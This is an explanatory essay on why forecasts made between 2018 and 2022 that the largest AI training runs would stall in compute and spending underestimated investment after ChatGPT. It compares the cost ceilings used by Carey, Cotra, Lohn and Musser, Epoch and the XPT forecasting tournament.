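# Why forecasts of stalling AI compute underestimated investment after ChatGPT

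## What did forecasters mean when they said AI compute would stall?

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The compute behind the largest systems grew very fast after 2012. Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts made stall forecasts, predicting that this growth would soon slow sharply or stop because continuing it would cost more than anyone could or would pay. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, technology companies and investors put far more money into AI computing than many of the analysts had allowed for. How wrong the forecasts were depends on what each forecaster expected to stop and on what "cost" means.

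### Compute, training and inference

Researchers measure AI compute by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that AI systems run on. Because the counts are so large, *AI and Compute*, a 2022 paper by Lohn and Musser from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a bigger unit, the petaFLOPS-day. One petaFLOPS-day is the number of operations a machine completes in a day at a thousand trillion per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. An ordinary laptop would need roughly a year to do that much. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, required about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, which would take the same laptop several thousand years.

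Forecasts that AI compute would stall were about the largest training runs, not all the computing that AI companies do, which is much larger. A training run is the single long computation that produces a finished model, while inference is running that model to answer users' requests. Both mostly use accelerators, which are chips built for this sort of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

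A training run is also only part of making a model. Developers run experiments first, and some attempts fail. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run in total. For the four models studied most closely, research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost, counting company shares as pay. Most figures for "the cost of training" leave out both the additional compute and the staff.

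### Three ways to price a training run

Even for the final run alone, there are three prices in common use, and they can differ by a factor of twenty.

The simplest measure of a run's cost is the cloud rental price, which is the number of chips times the hours they ran times what a cloud company charges for one chip for one hour. Amortised cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price attributed to the time the run used it, plus the cost of energy. Capital cost is the full purchase price of the computers.

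Suppose a company buys a cluster of chips for $1 billion, expects it to last four years, and trains one model on it for three months. The capital cost is $1 billion. Three months is one sixteenth of four years, so the amortised cost is about $62 million before energy. The company still owns the cluster afterwards and can use it for something else. Renting the same chips would probably cost more, since the cloud company has to cover its buildings and staff and make a profit. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as amortised estimates on average, which would put the rental price here near $125 million.

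The amortised figure involves some judgement. Cottier and colleagues write hardware down as fast as newer chips improve, rather than over a fixed life, so a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. Under their formula, the invented run would have an amortised cost of about $81 million if the cluster were new. The difference between the two methods is small compared with the gap between amortised and capital cost. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, they estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a capital cost of $800 million.

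The same ambiguity affected the early forecasts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, was the largest known training run in 2018. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) cites a statement by DeepMind's head that the hardware had cost as much as $35 million. The final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental rates. Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of the public rate, which would put the final run at perhaps $3 million, and he settled on $10 million for the whole experiment. All of these figures are defensible, and the right one depends on the purpose. Amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a model is worth training, and capital cost for judging who can afford to try.

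### The trend that OpenAI found in 2018

The argument about who would pay began with a blog post of 16 May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI estimated the compute behind well-known AI results and found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the long-standing pattern in which chips double in power about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, as a quotation in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records, and Carey worked from that number.)

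The full analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, is named after the systems at the two ends of the trend. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made deep learning popular in 2012, trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, using about 0.006 petaFLOPS-days of compute. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days by Carey's figure. For most systems, OpenAI counted the operations the design required. For the others, it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size is small compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

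People asked about money because of what was causing the growth. Chips had improved, but OpenAI attributed most of the increase to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while large results from the next two years used ten to a hundred. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, but by Carey's figures the price of a given amount of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so spending had to rise to make up the difference. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would grow from his figure of $10 million to $10 billion in about four years.

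OpenAI expected cost to "eventually" limit the use of more chips, but thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. It noted that the largest training runs of the day used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. It added that most neural-network compute was going to inference, so companies already had, or could afford to buy, much larger fleets of chips than they were using for training.

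Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post revised in February 2019, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. He argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, they had been overestimating both how much progress each increase produced and how long the increases could continue. Barring some major change, he expected AI progress to slow "pretty soon". That condition matters a good deal in hindsight, but his forecast was reasonable given how steeply compute had been growing.

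### A broken trend and a spending plateau

"Compute will stall" can mean that the compute used in the largest training runs can't keep doubling every 3.4 months, or that spending on the largest run will level off at some amount. People often made both claims together, but the two claims need very different evidence.

Arithmetic is nearly enough to show that the trend in AI compute had to break, without any theory of technology investment. Lohn and Musser extended the trend at constant cloud prices and found that a single training run would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, which is faster than it had recently been doing, the date moved only to May 2027, and the trend would have to end before then.

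The trend had probably ended already. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, counts less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021. The figures above are consistent with this, since GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOPS-days are just under twice AlphaGo Zero's 1,860, whereas three years at the old pace would have brought about ten doublings. By Lohn and Musser's own calculation, the trendline would have reached 20,000 petaFLOPS-days by the time GPT-3 appeared, more than five times what GPT-3 used, although they wrote at one point that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

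The claim that spending will plateau is much stronger than the claim that the 3.4-month doubling trend will end. To defend it, a forecaster has to estimate the most that anyone could or would spend on one training run, which requires a view about who pays and what they hope to get back. The end of the trend doesn't establish such a limit, so a forecaster can be right that the trend will end but badly wrong about spending. If the cost of the largest run triples every year instead of growing tenfold, it falls well below OpenAI's trend but still rises from $10 million to about $2.4 billion in five years.

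In 2019 Jérôme Pesenti, then Facebook's vice president for AI, claimed both that growth in compute would slow and that spending was nearing its limit. At a conference in July he predicted that developers would keep increasing their use of compute, but more slowly, "because you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year", according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019). He was right that the trend would break. He also said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment. In December he told *Wired* that top experiments cost seven figures and would not reach nine or ten because "nobody can afford that", in remarks reported by Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*. GPT-4's amortised cost was still below $100 million, the lowest nine-figure sum, but its capital cost was eight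 times that amount.

The level of a plateau matters as much as its existence. Carey expected that once the fast trend ended, compute might keep growing slowly with Moore's law. Spending would then plateau, because compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. But his ceiling for a private company was $20 billion for one experiment, while Pesenti's was below $100 million. Both forecasts describe a stall, but Carey's allows for far more growth before it.

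Lohn and Musser's forecast is harder to classify. They wrote in CSET's *AI and Compute* that the compute in future models would keep growing, but that the trend "will probably slow rather than end abruptly". They named no ceiling, although they thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as the search for the Higgs boson had cost, about $13 billion. Besides cost, they cited the scarcity of chips and the growing difficulty of coordinating thousands of them. However, they advised governments to put talent ahead of outspending rivals on computing power, which makes most sense if the period of rapidly growing budgets is nearly over.

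### The forecasts in order

Five forecasts matter most for what follows.

- **July 2018:** Carey gave the 3.5-month doubling at most 3.5 to 10 more years, depending on who paid and how fast compute got cheaper.
- **2020:** Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040.
- **January 2022:** Lohn and Musser expected the 3.4-month trend to break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not done so already.
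- **2022:** Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* redid Carey's analysis with a slower, six-month doubling and had it lasting about 8, 12 or 18 more years, with most weight on 8.
- **June to October 2022:** Superforecasters, people with proven records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median of $35 million for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024.

The last of these comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI and other dangers. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's results with Cotra's. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

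Cotra's forecast was not a stall forecast in the ordinary sense, but it belongs on the list because it shows that a much higher estimate was available at the time. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges her "pretty close" on willingness to spend. The lower forecasts were not wrong simply because nobody could have imagined that much spending.

Three assumptions could have kept a forecast low, and few forecasters spelled them out. The first is that the money for training comes out of research budgets. Carey used the research and development spending of Amazon and Google, around $20 billion a year each, as his limit for the private sector. The second is that revenue from consumers will not surge. Hadshar reports that some XPT forecasters expected little profit from spending more on training and suspected that companies would soon realize this. The third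 is that large companies will not finance AI as infrastructure, from their balance sheets and with debt, as a utility finances a power station. Cotra did not assume this. In 2020 she counted the cash that the largest technology companies held, more than $100 billion each at Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, and added what they might borrow against their market value.

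## How did they decide how much anyone could spend on a training run?

Forecasters estimated the most anyone could spend on one training run from other large sums, including research budgets, spending on particle physics, company cash and the cost of the Moon landings. They had no direct evidence of the limit because the largest runs of 2018 cost a few million dollars, far less than companies could afford. Their estimates ranged from about $13 billion to well over $200 billion.

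### From a ceiling to a date

Carey needed three numbers: what the largest experiment cost in 2018, how fast that cost was rising, and the most that anyone could pay. The time left on the trend is then:

years left = log10(ceiling ÷ current cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

The logarithm is the number of times the cost can grow tenfold before it reaches the ceiling. A company's ceiling of $20 billion is 2,000 times his starting cost of $10 million, or 3.3 tenfold steps. A government's ceiling of $200 billion is 4.3 steps above the starting cost.

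The length of a step depends on how fast compute grows and how fast its price falls. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.969 years, while its price fell tenfold every 12 years on the recent trend or every 4 years on the long-run one. Carey put a step at 1.13 years with the slower fall in prices and 1.39 years with the faster one. Multiplying by the number of steps gives 3.7 to 4.6 years for a company, which he reported as roughly 3.5 to 4.5, and 4.9 to 6.0 years for the US government, which he reported as 5 to 6.

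A footnote in Carey's post mistakenly subtracts the price trend from 0.969, which is the number of years compute took to grow tenfold. The price trend is in tenfolds per year, so it should be subtracted from compute's growth rate, which is 1 ÷ 0.969, or 1.032 tenfolds per year. Cost then rises by 1.032 − 0.083 = 0.949 tenfolds per year if prices fall slowly and by 1.032 − 0.25 = 0.782 if they fall fast. A tenfold rise in cost therefore takes 1.05 or 1.28 years.

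| Ceiling | Tenfold steps from $10 million | Carey's result, unrounded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (a company) | 3.3 | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| $200 billion (the US government) | 4.3 | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| $200 billion, with compute 1,000 times cheaper than the trend | 7.3 | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

The last row allows for specialised chips that would make compute far cheaper than the ordinary trend, and it supplies the upper end of his overall range of 3.5 to 10 years. Correcting the slip brings every date forward by a few months but doesn't change the conclusion. He was a bit lucky, because 0.969 is so close to one that it nearly equals its reciprocal. With a six-month doubling time, the same footnote would have implied that cost rises tenfold every seven and a half months while compute takes twenty months to grow that much.

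The date when the trend ends also depends little on the ceiling. Cost rises so fast that a ceiling ten times too low moves that date only about a year earlier. Starting from $3 million, Carey's estimate for the final run alone, would move it six to eight months later. The calculation is therefore not evidence for the ceiling, which is one of its inputs.

The ceiling matters more when growth is slower. For its 2022 rerun, Epoch AI took the six-month doubling from its own larger dataset and described three scenarios:

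- **About 8 more years:** the price of compute falls tenfold in 12 years and specialised chips help very little. Epoch gave this a weight of 75 percent.
- **About 12 more years:** the price falls tenfold in 7 years and better chips add 3 years. This got 20 percent.
- **About 18 more years:** the price falls tenfold in 4 years and better chips add 6 years. This got 5 percent.

These figures match the corrected formula if the start stays at $10 million and the ceiling at the government's $200 billion. The first scenario, for instance, gives 8.3 years. With the company ceiling of $20 billion it would give 6.4 years, so choosing a government rather than a company now adds about two years, compared with one year on the faster trend. Epoch expected growth to slow afterwards towards the older rate of a doubling about every 20 months. It called its results projections, meaning what past trends would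 imply if they continued, and made no separate forecast of spending.

The 3.4-month trend broke long before anyone ran out of money. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million at cloud prices, by the estimate that Lohn and Musser considered most accurate, which is less than a four-thousandth of the $20 billion ceiling. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey thought this bold, because private organisations would have hit their spending limit by then. Brockman was wrong, but not for the reason Carey gave, since developers stopped scaling at that pace while the largest known runs still cost only millions. The ceilings measured what organisations could pay, but spending in 2020 was limited by what they wanted to pay, which no one could have predicted from a company's accounts.

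### Research budgets and balance sheets

Carey's private ceiling of $20 billion came from the research and development (R&D) budgets of Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion).

This budget is very generous in that it puts a whole year's R&D money into a single experiment, leaving nothing for salaries or other projects. But it is also too narrow, because R&D expense mostly excludes the purchase price of data centres, which companies book as long-lived assets. A training run needs a data centre full of chips above all, and the budget he picked leaves out most of the money that would pay for one. He also held the budgets fixed, but this matters little because doubling them adds only about four months.

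In her 2020 report, Cotra tried to estimate when developers would be able to afford the compute for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She forecast both near-term and long-term spending, and Hadshar quotes her reasoning for each.

Cotra's near-term forecast ran to 2025. She guessed that the largest unreleased training run had already cost between $2 million and $8 million. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would require spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with what companies like Google could afford. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Even if AI was not yet profitable, she thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs costing a few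 hundred million dollars, based on promising research and "very modest value-added".

The long-term part assumed that a company had already done a $1 billion run and now saw a chance of building a transformative model. Cotra then worked out what it could raise:

1. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion.
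2. Such companies' market values were about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion.
3. A company could perhaps borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a project like this, which is another $100 billion to $500 billion.
4. By 2040, then, a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project as a whole.
5. The whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run, which leaves about $100 billion for that run.

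Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

The steps are imprecise, since dividing a project budget of $200 billion to $500 billion by anything from 2 to 10 could leave between $20 billion and $250 billion for the final run. Still, they describe how a large company pays for something it badly wants better than an R&D budget does. An R&D budget covers one year's expense, whereas Cotra counted savings and credit. She also pointed out that only a few people at the top of each company would have to agree to spend the cash.

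Cotra's ceiling was high, but she didn't forecast especially fast growth in the near term. She expected spending on one run not to pass $20 billion until the mid-2030s, even though Carey had thought a company could in principle spend that much in 2018. Unlike Carey, Cotra forecast a path as well as a limit, so people could check her forecast against actual spending long before anyone reached the limit.

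In August 2022 she published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which gave reasons to expect both less and more investment. A market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, and in a passage that Hadshar quotes, she wrote that a $1 billion run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely". This was consistent with her method, in which a company's power to borrow depended on its market value. But she also described her original forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms as simple trendlines "which I didn't put very much thought into". She thought a better model would make progress depend on investment in research, and that demand for investment in hardware and software research would probably grow beyond the historical trend if AI systems soon found lucrative uses.

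The second revision, three months before ChatGPT, was the more important one, but it didn't lead her to raise the $1 billion figure. Her spending forecast has still held up reasonably well. According to Astral Codex Ten, her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year when the true figure was nearer 200 percent.

### Megaprojects as a yardstick

Lohn and Musser didn't estimate anyone's budget. They worked out what the trend would cost and compared it with some famously expensive things.

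They based their costs on the price of renting Google's TPU chips through the cloud, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. They chose cloud prices because these include overheads and most large AI projects had used cloud services. To avoid exaggerating the cost, they assumed that the chips ran continuously at their advertised top speed. On that assumption, GPT-3 cost $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million was more realistic. Using the higher figure would have made all their dates about five months earlier.

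They then extended the 3.4-month doubling at constant prices. At the end of 2021 the trend called for a model costing more than $450 million, and after that the cost of the largest run would pass:

- the National Ignition Facility, a US laser-fusion laboratory that cost $3.5 billion, by October 2022
- the search for the Higgs boson, at $13.25 billion, by May 2023
- a year of the Apollo programme, which they put at $450 billion in today's economy, in October 2024
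- the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, in June 2026

Their forecast of a break within two to three years came from drawing the line at the Higgs search.

As with the earlier calculation, the date hardly depends on the ceiling. Raising it from $13 billion to $450 billion would have delayed the break by only 17 months. The weak point is the judgement that a Higgs-sized sum was improbable. Lohn and Musser gave no argument for it beyond the size of the number, and they didn't say who would be paying. When they estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion) would cost more than $2 billion to train, they called that a very high price but "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". They didn't consider whether Microsoft could also afford it, though on Cotra's figures the company held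 fifty times as much in cash.

Chips could have set a lower limit than money, so Lohn and Musser checked this too. They estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year, which they said was probably an overestimate. By December 2025, the trend would require a single model to use every accelerator in every data centre for three years, so a shortage of chips would also have broken the trend. But the chip supply didn't justify a low ceiling on spending, because their $2 billion model needed only 83,000 GPUs for a year, or about 0.2 percent of the annual supply.

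Lohn and Musser wrongly gave Apollo's annual expense as 2.2 percent of GDP. They cited the US Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which gives 2.2 percent as Apollo's share of federal spending in its peak year and 0.4 percent as its share of GDP. At 0.4 percent, the equivalent sum would be about $82 billion, and the trend would have passed it in early 2024. The error doesn't change their conclusion, which they based on the Higgs search.

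Two forecasts based their spending ceilings on a share of GDP. Carey assumed that the government could spend at most 1 percent of US GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. Cotra capped long-run spending on a single training run at the same percentage and let the cap grow with the economy at about 3 percent a year. Both cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but the sources disagree about what those projects cost.

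| Source | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | about 1% of GDP | about 0.5% of GDP |
| Lohn and Musser | not used | 2.2% of GDP a year |
| Cotra, as quoted by Hadshar | 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years | 3.6% of one year's GDP, spread over four peak years |
| Congressional Research Service | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |

Some of the discrepancy comes from different definitions. Carey described his 1 percent as peak spending, but the source he quotes compares three years of costs with the GDP of 1945 alone. For Apollo he used NASA's entire 1966 budget of $4.5 billion, of which the Congressional Research Service attributes $3.0 billion to Apollo. Cotra's Manhattan figure averages 0.34 percent a year, which is consistent with a peak of 0.4 percent. Her Apollo figure averages 0.9 percent a year, which is too high for a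 peak of 0.4 percent, since four years at that rate would total only 1.6 percent.

The best-documented precedent for one year's spending is 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $80 billion in 2018. Using that figure in the formula shortens the government's limit by five or six months. But one of Carey's footnotes gives a much larger precedent. The United States spent an average of 30 percent of its defence budget on nuclear weapons from 1947 to 1952, and 15 percent of GDP on defence in 1952. Carey multiplied the two to get 4.5 percent of GDP. This combines a six-year average with a single year's figure and is probably too high for the earlier years, but it suggests that the United States once spent several times his 1 percent on a related programme.

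The history therefore supports almost any ceiling between 0.4 and 4.5 percent of GDP, depending on which programme one picks. Past spending also can't establish a maximum, because a country that spent 0.4 percent of its GDP on going to the Moon might have been able to afford twice as much.

The choice of cap makes little difference to Cotra's forecast for the years we can check soon, because her cap only starts to limit spending in the 2040s. One percent of US GDP, growing at 3 percent a year from $200 billion in 2018, would be about $380 billion in 2040, nearly four times what she expected developers to spend on a training run by then. Until the 2040s, her forecast depends on how much money companies can raise.

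### Paying for a bomb and paying for a product

The Congressional Research Service wrote its comparison because some politicians wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. It was sceptical of the analogy, partly for a reason that applies to AI with little change. The government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas new energy technology would have to compete for private buyers to succeed.

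US funding for energy research had already risen and fallen with the price of oil. After the oil embargo of 1973, the government raised its spending on energy technology, which averaged about $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980 (in 2008 dollars), the same as the Apollo program's average. When oil became cheap again, funding fell steadily through the 1980s. A corporation that Congress had set up to support synthetic fuels closed in 1986, partly because lower energy prices had removed the reason for it.

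If a project will never earn anything, its cost as a share of national income is a sensible measure of the burden, and past projects are a fair guide to how much a country will tolerate. Investors in a commercial project care instead about whether they'll get back more than they put in. Suppose a training run costs $20 billion and investors expect it to bring in $30 billion. A company might well raise the money, even if it would never give away $1 billion for science. If investors then lower their expectations to $10 billion, the run becomes unaffordable, although neither the company's cash nor the country's GDP has changed.

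The commercial limit could also be lower than what governments have spent on megaprojects. A government can tax people and needn't show a profit, while a company with poor sales would struggle to raise even a small fraction of what Apollo cost. The megaproject comparison could have been wrong in either direction because it leaves out expected revenue, which determines how much a company can spend.

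Megaprojects aren't even a very stable guide to what governments will pay. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, roughly fifteen times as much. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a "blank check" in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about what the money was for. An analyst who asked in 1942 how much Congress would spend on an atomic bomb would probably have gotten a number that was far too low.

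Most of the early methods, then, measured the wrong source of money for a commercial boom. Carey's company ceiling was one firm's research expense for one year. His government ceiling, which also follows from Epoch's numbers, was taxpayers' money, as were most of the sums Lohn and Musser used for comparison. Cotra got closest, because a company would draw on cash and credit, and lenders and shareholders care about future earnings. But even her 2020 forecast had no term for what customers would pay. She assumed a strong incentive to build a transformative model and asked how much a company could then raise.

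Carey did see that economic returns could change his answer. He described his figures as upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner if AI research proved less economically useful than expected. He thought it could last much more than a decade only if economic output began growing tenfold or more every year. The main way this could happen was through enormous gains from some extremely powerful AI, and those gains would also justify the investment.

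AI could also fall well between those two cases, earning enough to pay for larger and larger models without dramatically changing GDP. His ceilings would stay the same, because neither a 2017 research budget nor a fixed share of GDP depends on what AI earns. This was a small flaw for the question he was asking, because a 3.5-month doubling would have outrun any ordinary growth in revenue within a few years. It is a much bigger flaw if one treats the ceilings as a guide to actual spending, and people did use the post that way. One team in the 2022 XPT tournament, for example, cited it as a reason to expect low spending.

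Lohn and Musser took a similar step when they turned to policy. After showing that the trend would break, they wrote that future progress would probably depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. They therefore wanted the United States to train more AI researchers and issue more H-1B visas, which let skilled foreigners work in the country. They also advised the planned National AI Research Resource, a programme to give academics computing power and data, not to rely mainly on computing power to help them.

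Some of this advice is good whatever happens to compute, because better algorithms are useful at any budget and researchers need to know how to use the machines they get. Putting talent ahead of computing power is riskier, since budgets could keep growing quickly after the trend broke. Their third recommendation, that the government encourage companies to give vetted outside researchers access to their largest models, doesn't carry that risk. The case for it gets stronger as training runs get more expensive, because fewer people can afford to train such models themselves.

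## What did forecasters expect training to cost just before ChatGPT?

In the XPT, the forecasting tournament that closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the median superforecaster expected the largest AI experiment to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and the median expert expected $60 million. The XPT is better evidence of what careful outsiders believed in 2022 than the figures Carey, Cotra, and Lohn and Musser worked out alone or in pairs, because its participants had months to argue, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for accuracy.

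### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. Sources differ on how many of its 169 participants were superforecasters. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped. The tournament's own report lists 80 experts (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate), which leaves 89 superforecasters.

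Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the two sides debated again and revised their answers. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments.

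The organisers promised to pay prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions after those dates, and they also rewarded good rationales. For long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). This let them pay forecasters without waiting decades, but it can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares.

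For Question 46, participants forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted, and a panel of experts would settle the answer if there was no authoritative source. Most participants skipped the question. It was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts, so the expert median comes from a small group in which only 5 to 7 people specialised in AI.

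### A quick rise, then almost nothing

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median for 2024 | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median for 2030 | about $100 million | about $180 million |
| Implied yearly growth, 2024 to 2050 | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |

The growth rates come from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares the tournament's forecasts with a model that Epoch AI published in 2023. Based on past growth, Epoch assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34 to 91 percent a year. The top of the experts' range is far below the bottom of Epoch's.

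These rates are averages over 26 years, and the expected growth slows sharply within that period. Several teams thought that the largest runs of 2022 cost about $10 million. Reaching $35 million by the end of 2024 takes growth of nearly 80 percent a year, so the forecast slowdown starts after that. Going from $35 million to $100 million by 2030 takes only 19 percent a year. The superforecasters' median doubling time of 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050 implies a cost of about $300 million in 2050, so they expected growth of less than 6 percent a year after 2030.

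The superforecasters were also quite confident. The typical one gave a 90 percent range of $10 million to $70 million for 2024. At 11 percent growth a year, the top of that range would reach only about $1 billion by 2050. The typical superforecaster therefore saw roughly a one-in-twenty chance that any training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2050, whereas Cotra had forecast a run of that size by 2025.

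This was a forecast that spending would level off at a sum many companies could already afford, which is a much stronger claim than saying that OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend had to break.

The 2024 forecast had a different problem, an outdated starting point. Hadshar notes that if GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, as Epoch estimated, then the median forecast of $35 million for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed that October. Participants couldn't have known this, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023.

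If the superforecasters had known that the largest training run cost $40 million to $50 million rather than $10 million, and had assumed the same growth, their median forecast would have been about $140 million to $175 million for 2024 and $400 million to $500 million for 2030. The 2030 figure would still have been at most half of what Cotra expected for 2025. Missing information can therefore explain most of why their 2024 forecast was low, but not why their later forecasts were.

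The later figures also mattered more to anyone using the forecasts. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending was the biggest reason. In Epoch's model, the date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers and to 2052 with the experts', again mainly because of spending growth, while the starting level hardly mattered. Participants would probably have rejected both models, so these dates aren't their own forecasts of transformative AI.

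### What discussion did to the experts

The experts' initial forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered theirs and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. A reader posted the tournament report's charts of these changes under an article by Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, adding that the experts' forecasts had looked too low even before they lowered them. Another reader suspected groupthink, reasoning that superforecasters learn from earlier tournaments to defer to one another.

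Groupthink among superforecasters wouldn't by itself explain why the experts lowered their forecasts. The experts may have found the superforecasters' arguments persuasive or trusted their record. With fewer than 20 experts answering, the median could also have fallen because a few people with high forecasts dropped out. One participant recalled that everyone had been participating for months by the time the two groups met, and that posting in the forum was optional by then. Still, the discussion probably made the experts' forecasts worse.

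Cotra thought both groups were "massively underestimating" future spending. In August 2022 she said a $1 billion training run by 2025 looked a little less likely, but in 2023 she wrote that the largest run would probably cost more than that by 2025.

### The reasons for low forecasts

The teams' rationales show how people arrived at such small numbers. According to one team, whose median was on the low side, the main split was between members with low forecasts, who applied a modest multiplier to the cost of current projects, and those with high forecasts, who followed Cotra and expected spending to grow quickly towards limits set by company budgets, the value AI had demonstrated, or the cost of past megaprojects.

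Forecasters who started from current costs expected little growth because costs seemed to have stopped rising. One team wrote that training had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". It put AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program from 2017, in the same range as PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. This was a fair reading of the public record, since the largest known runs had barely grown between 2018 and 2021. But a few flat years are weak evidence about the next eight, let alone the next 28, and spending had risen enormously before them.

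Technology companies were also cutting back in 2022. One team cited "belt-tightening" at Meta and Google and suggested that the period of easy money might be over. Cotra noticed the same downturn but changed her view only slightly. It is reasonable to lower a forecast for 2024 after a bad year for technology shares, but such a year has almost no bearing on a forecast for 2050.

Other participants thought that developers were running out of text. DeepMind's Chinchilla research, published in 2022, found that developers were making language models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team concluded that there wouldn't be enough data for models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and that developers would therefore train smaller models with less compute. That conclusion depends on text being scarce, because training compute depends on model size multiplied by the amount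 of data, and a smaller model trained on much more text can need just as much compute. Another forecaster found the argument persuasive for text but wasn't sure why the shortage would last, since developers could turn to video and other data.

Several teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the cost of training larger models, and one thought costs might fall after 2030. Costs could fall if developers wanted only a fixed level of performance. But through the 2010s, spending on the largest training runs had risen even as compute got cheaper.

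Some participants didn't expect the spending to pay off at all. According to one rationale, researchers might have just been showing off, and companies might be "about to come to their senses". Of all the arguments for low forecasts, this was the most directly about whether investors expected to get their money back, which would decide the outcome. The rationales Hadshar quotes don't include a figure for what AI might earn, so it's hard to tell whether this was a considered estimate or a general suspicion of hype.

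Two arguments concerned the cost of a single experiment, not total AI spending. One team observed that developers seemed to agree that training runs shouldn't last more than a few months, which would limit the cost of a run if developers could use only so many chips at once. The team also thought that AI might become modular, with many small training runs producing parts that work together. A forecaster who believed this could have correctly predicted a boom in total investment and still answered $35 million to question 46.

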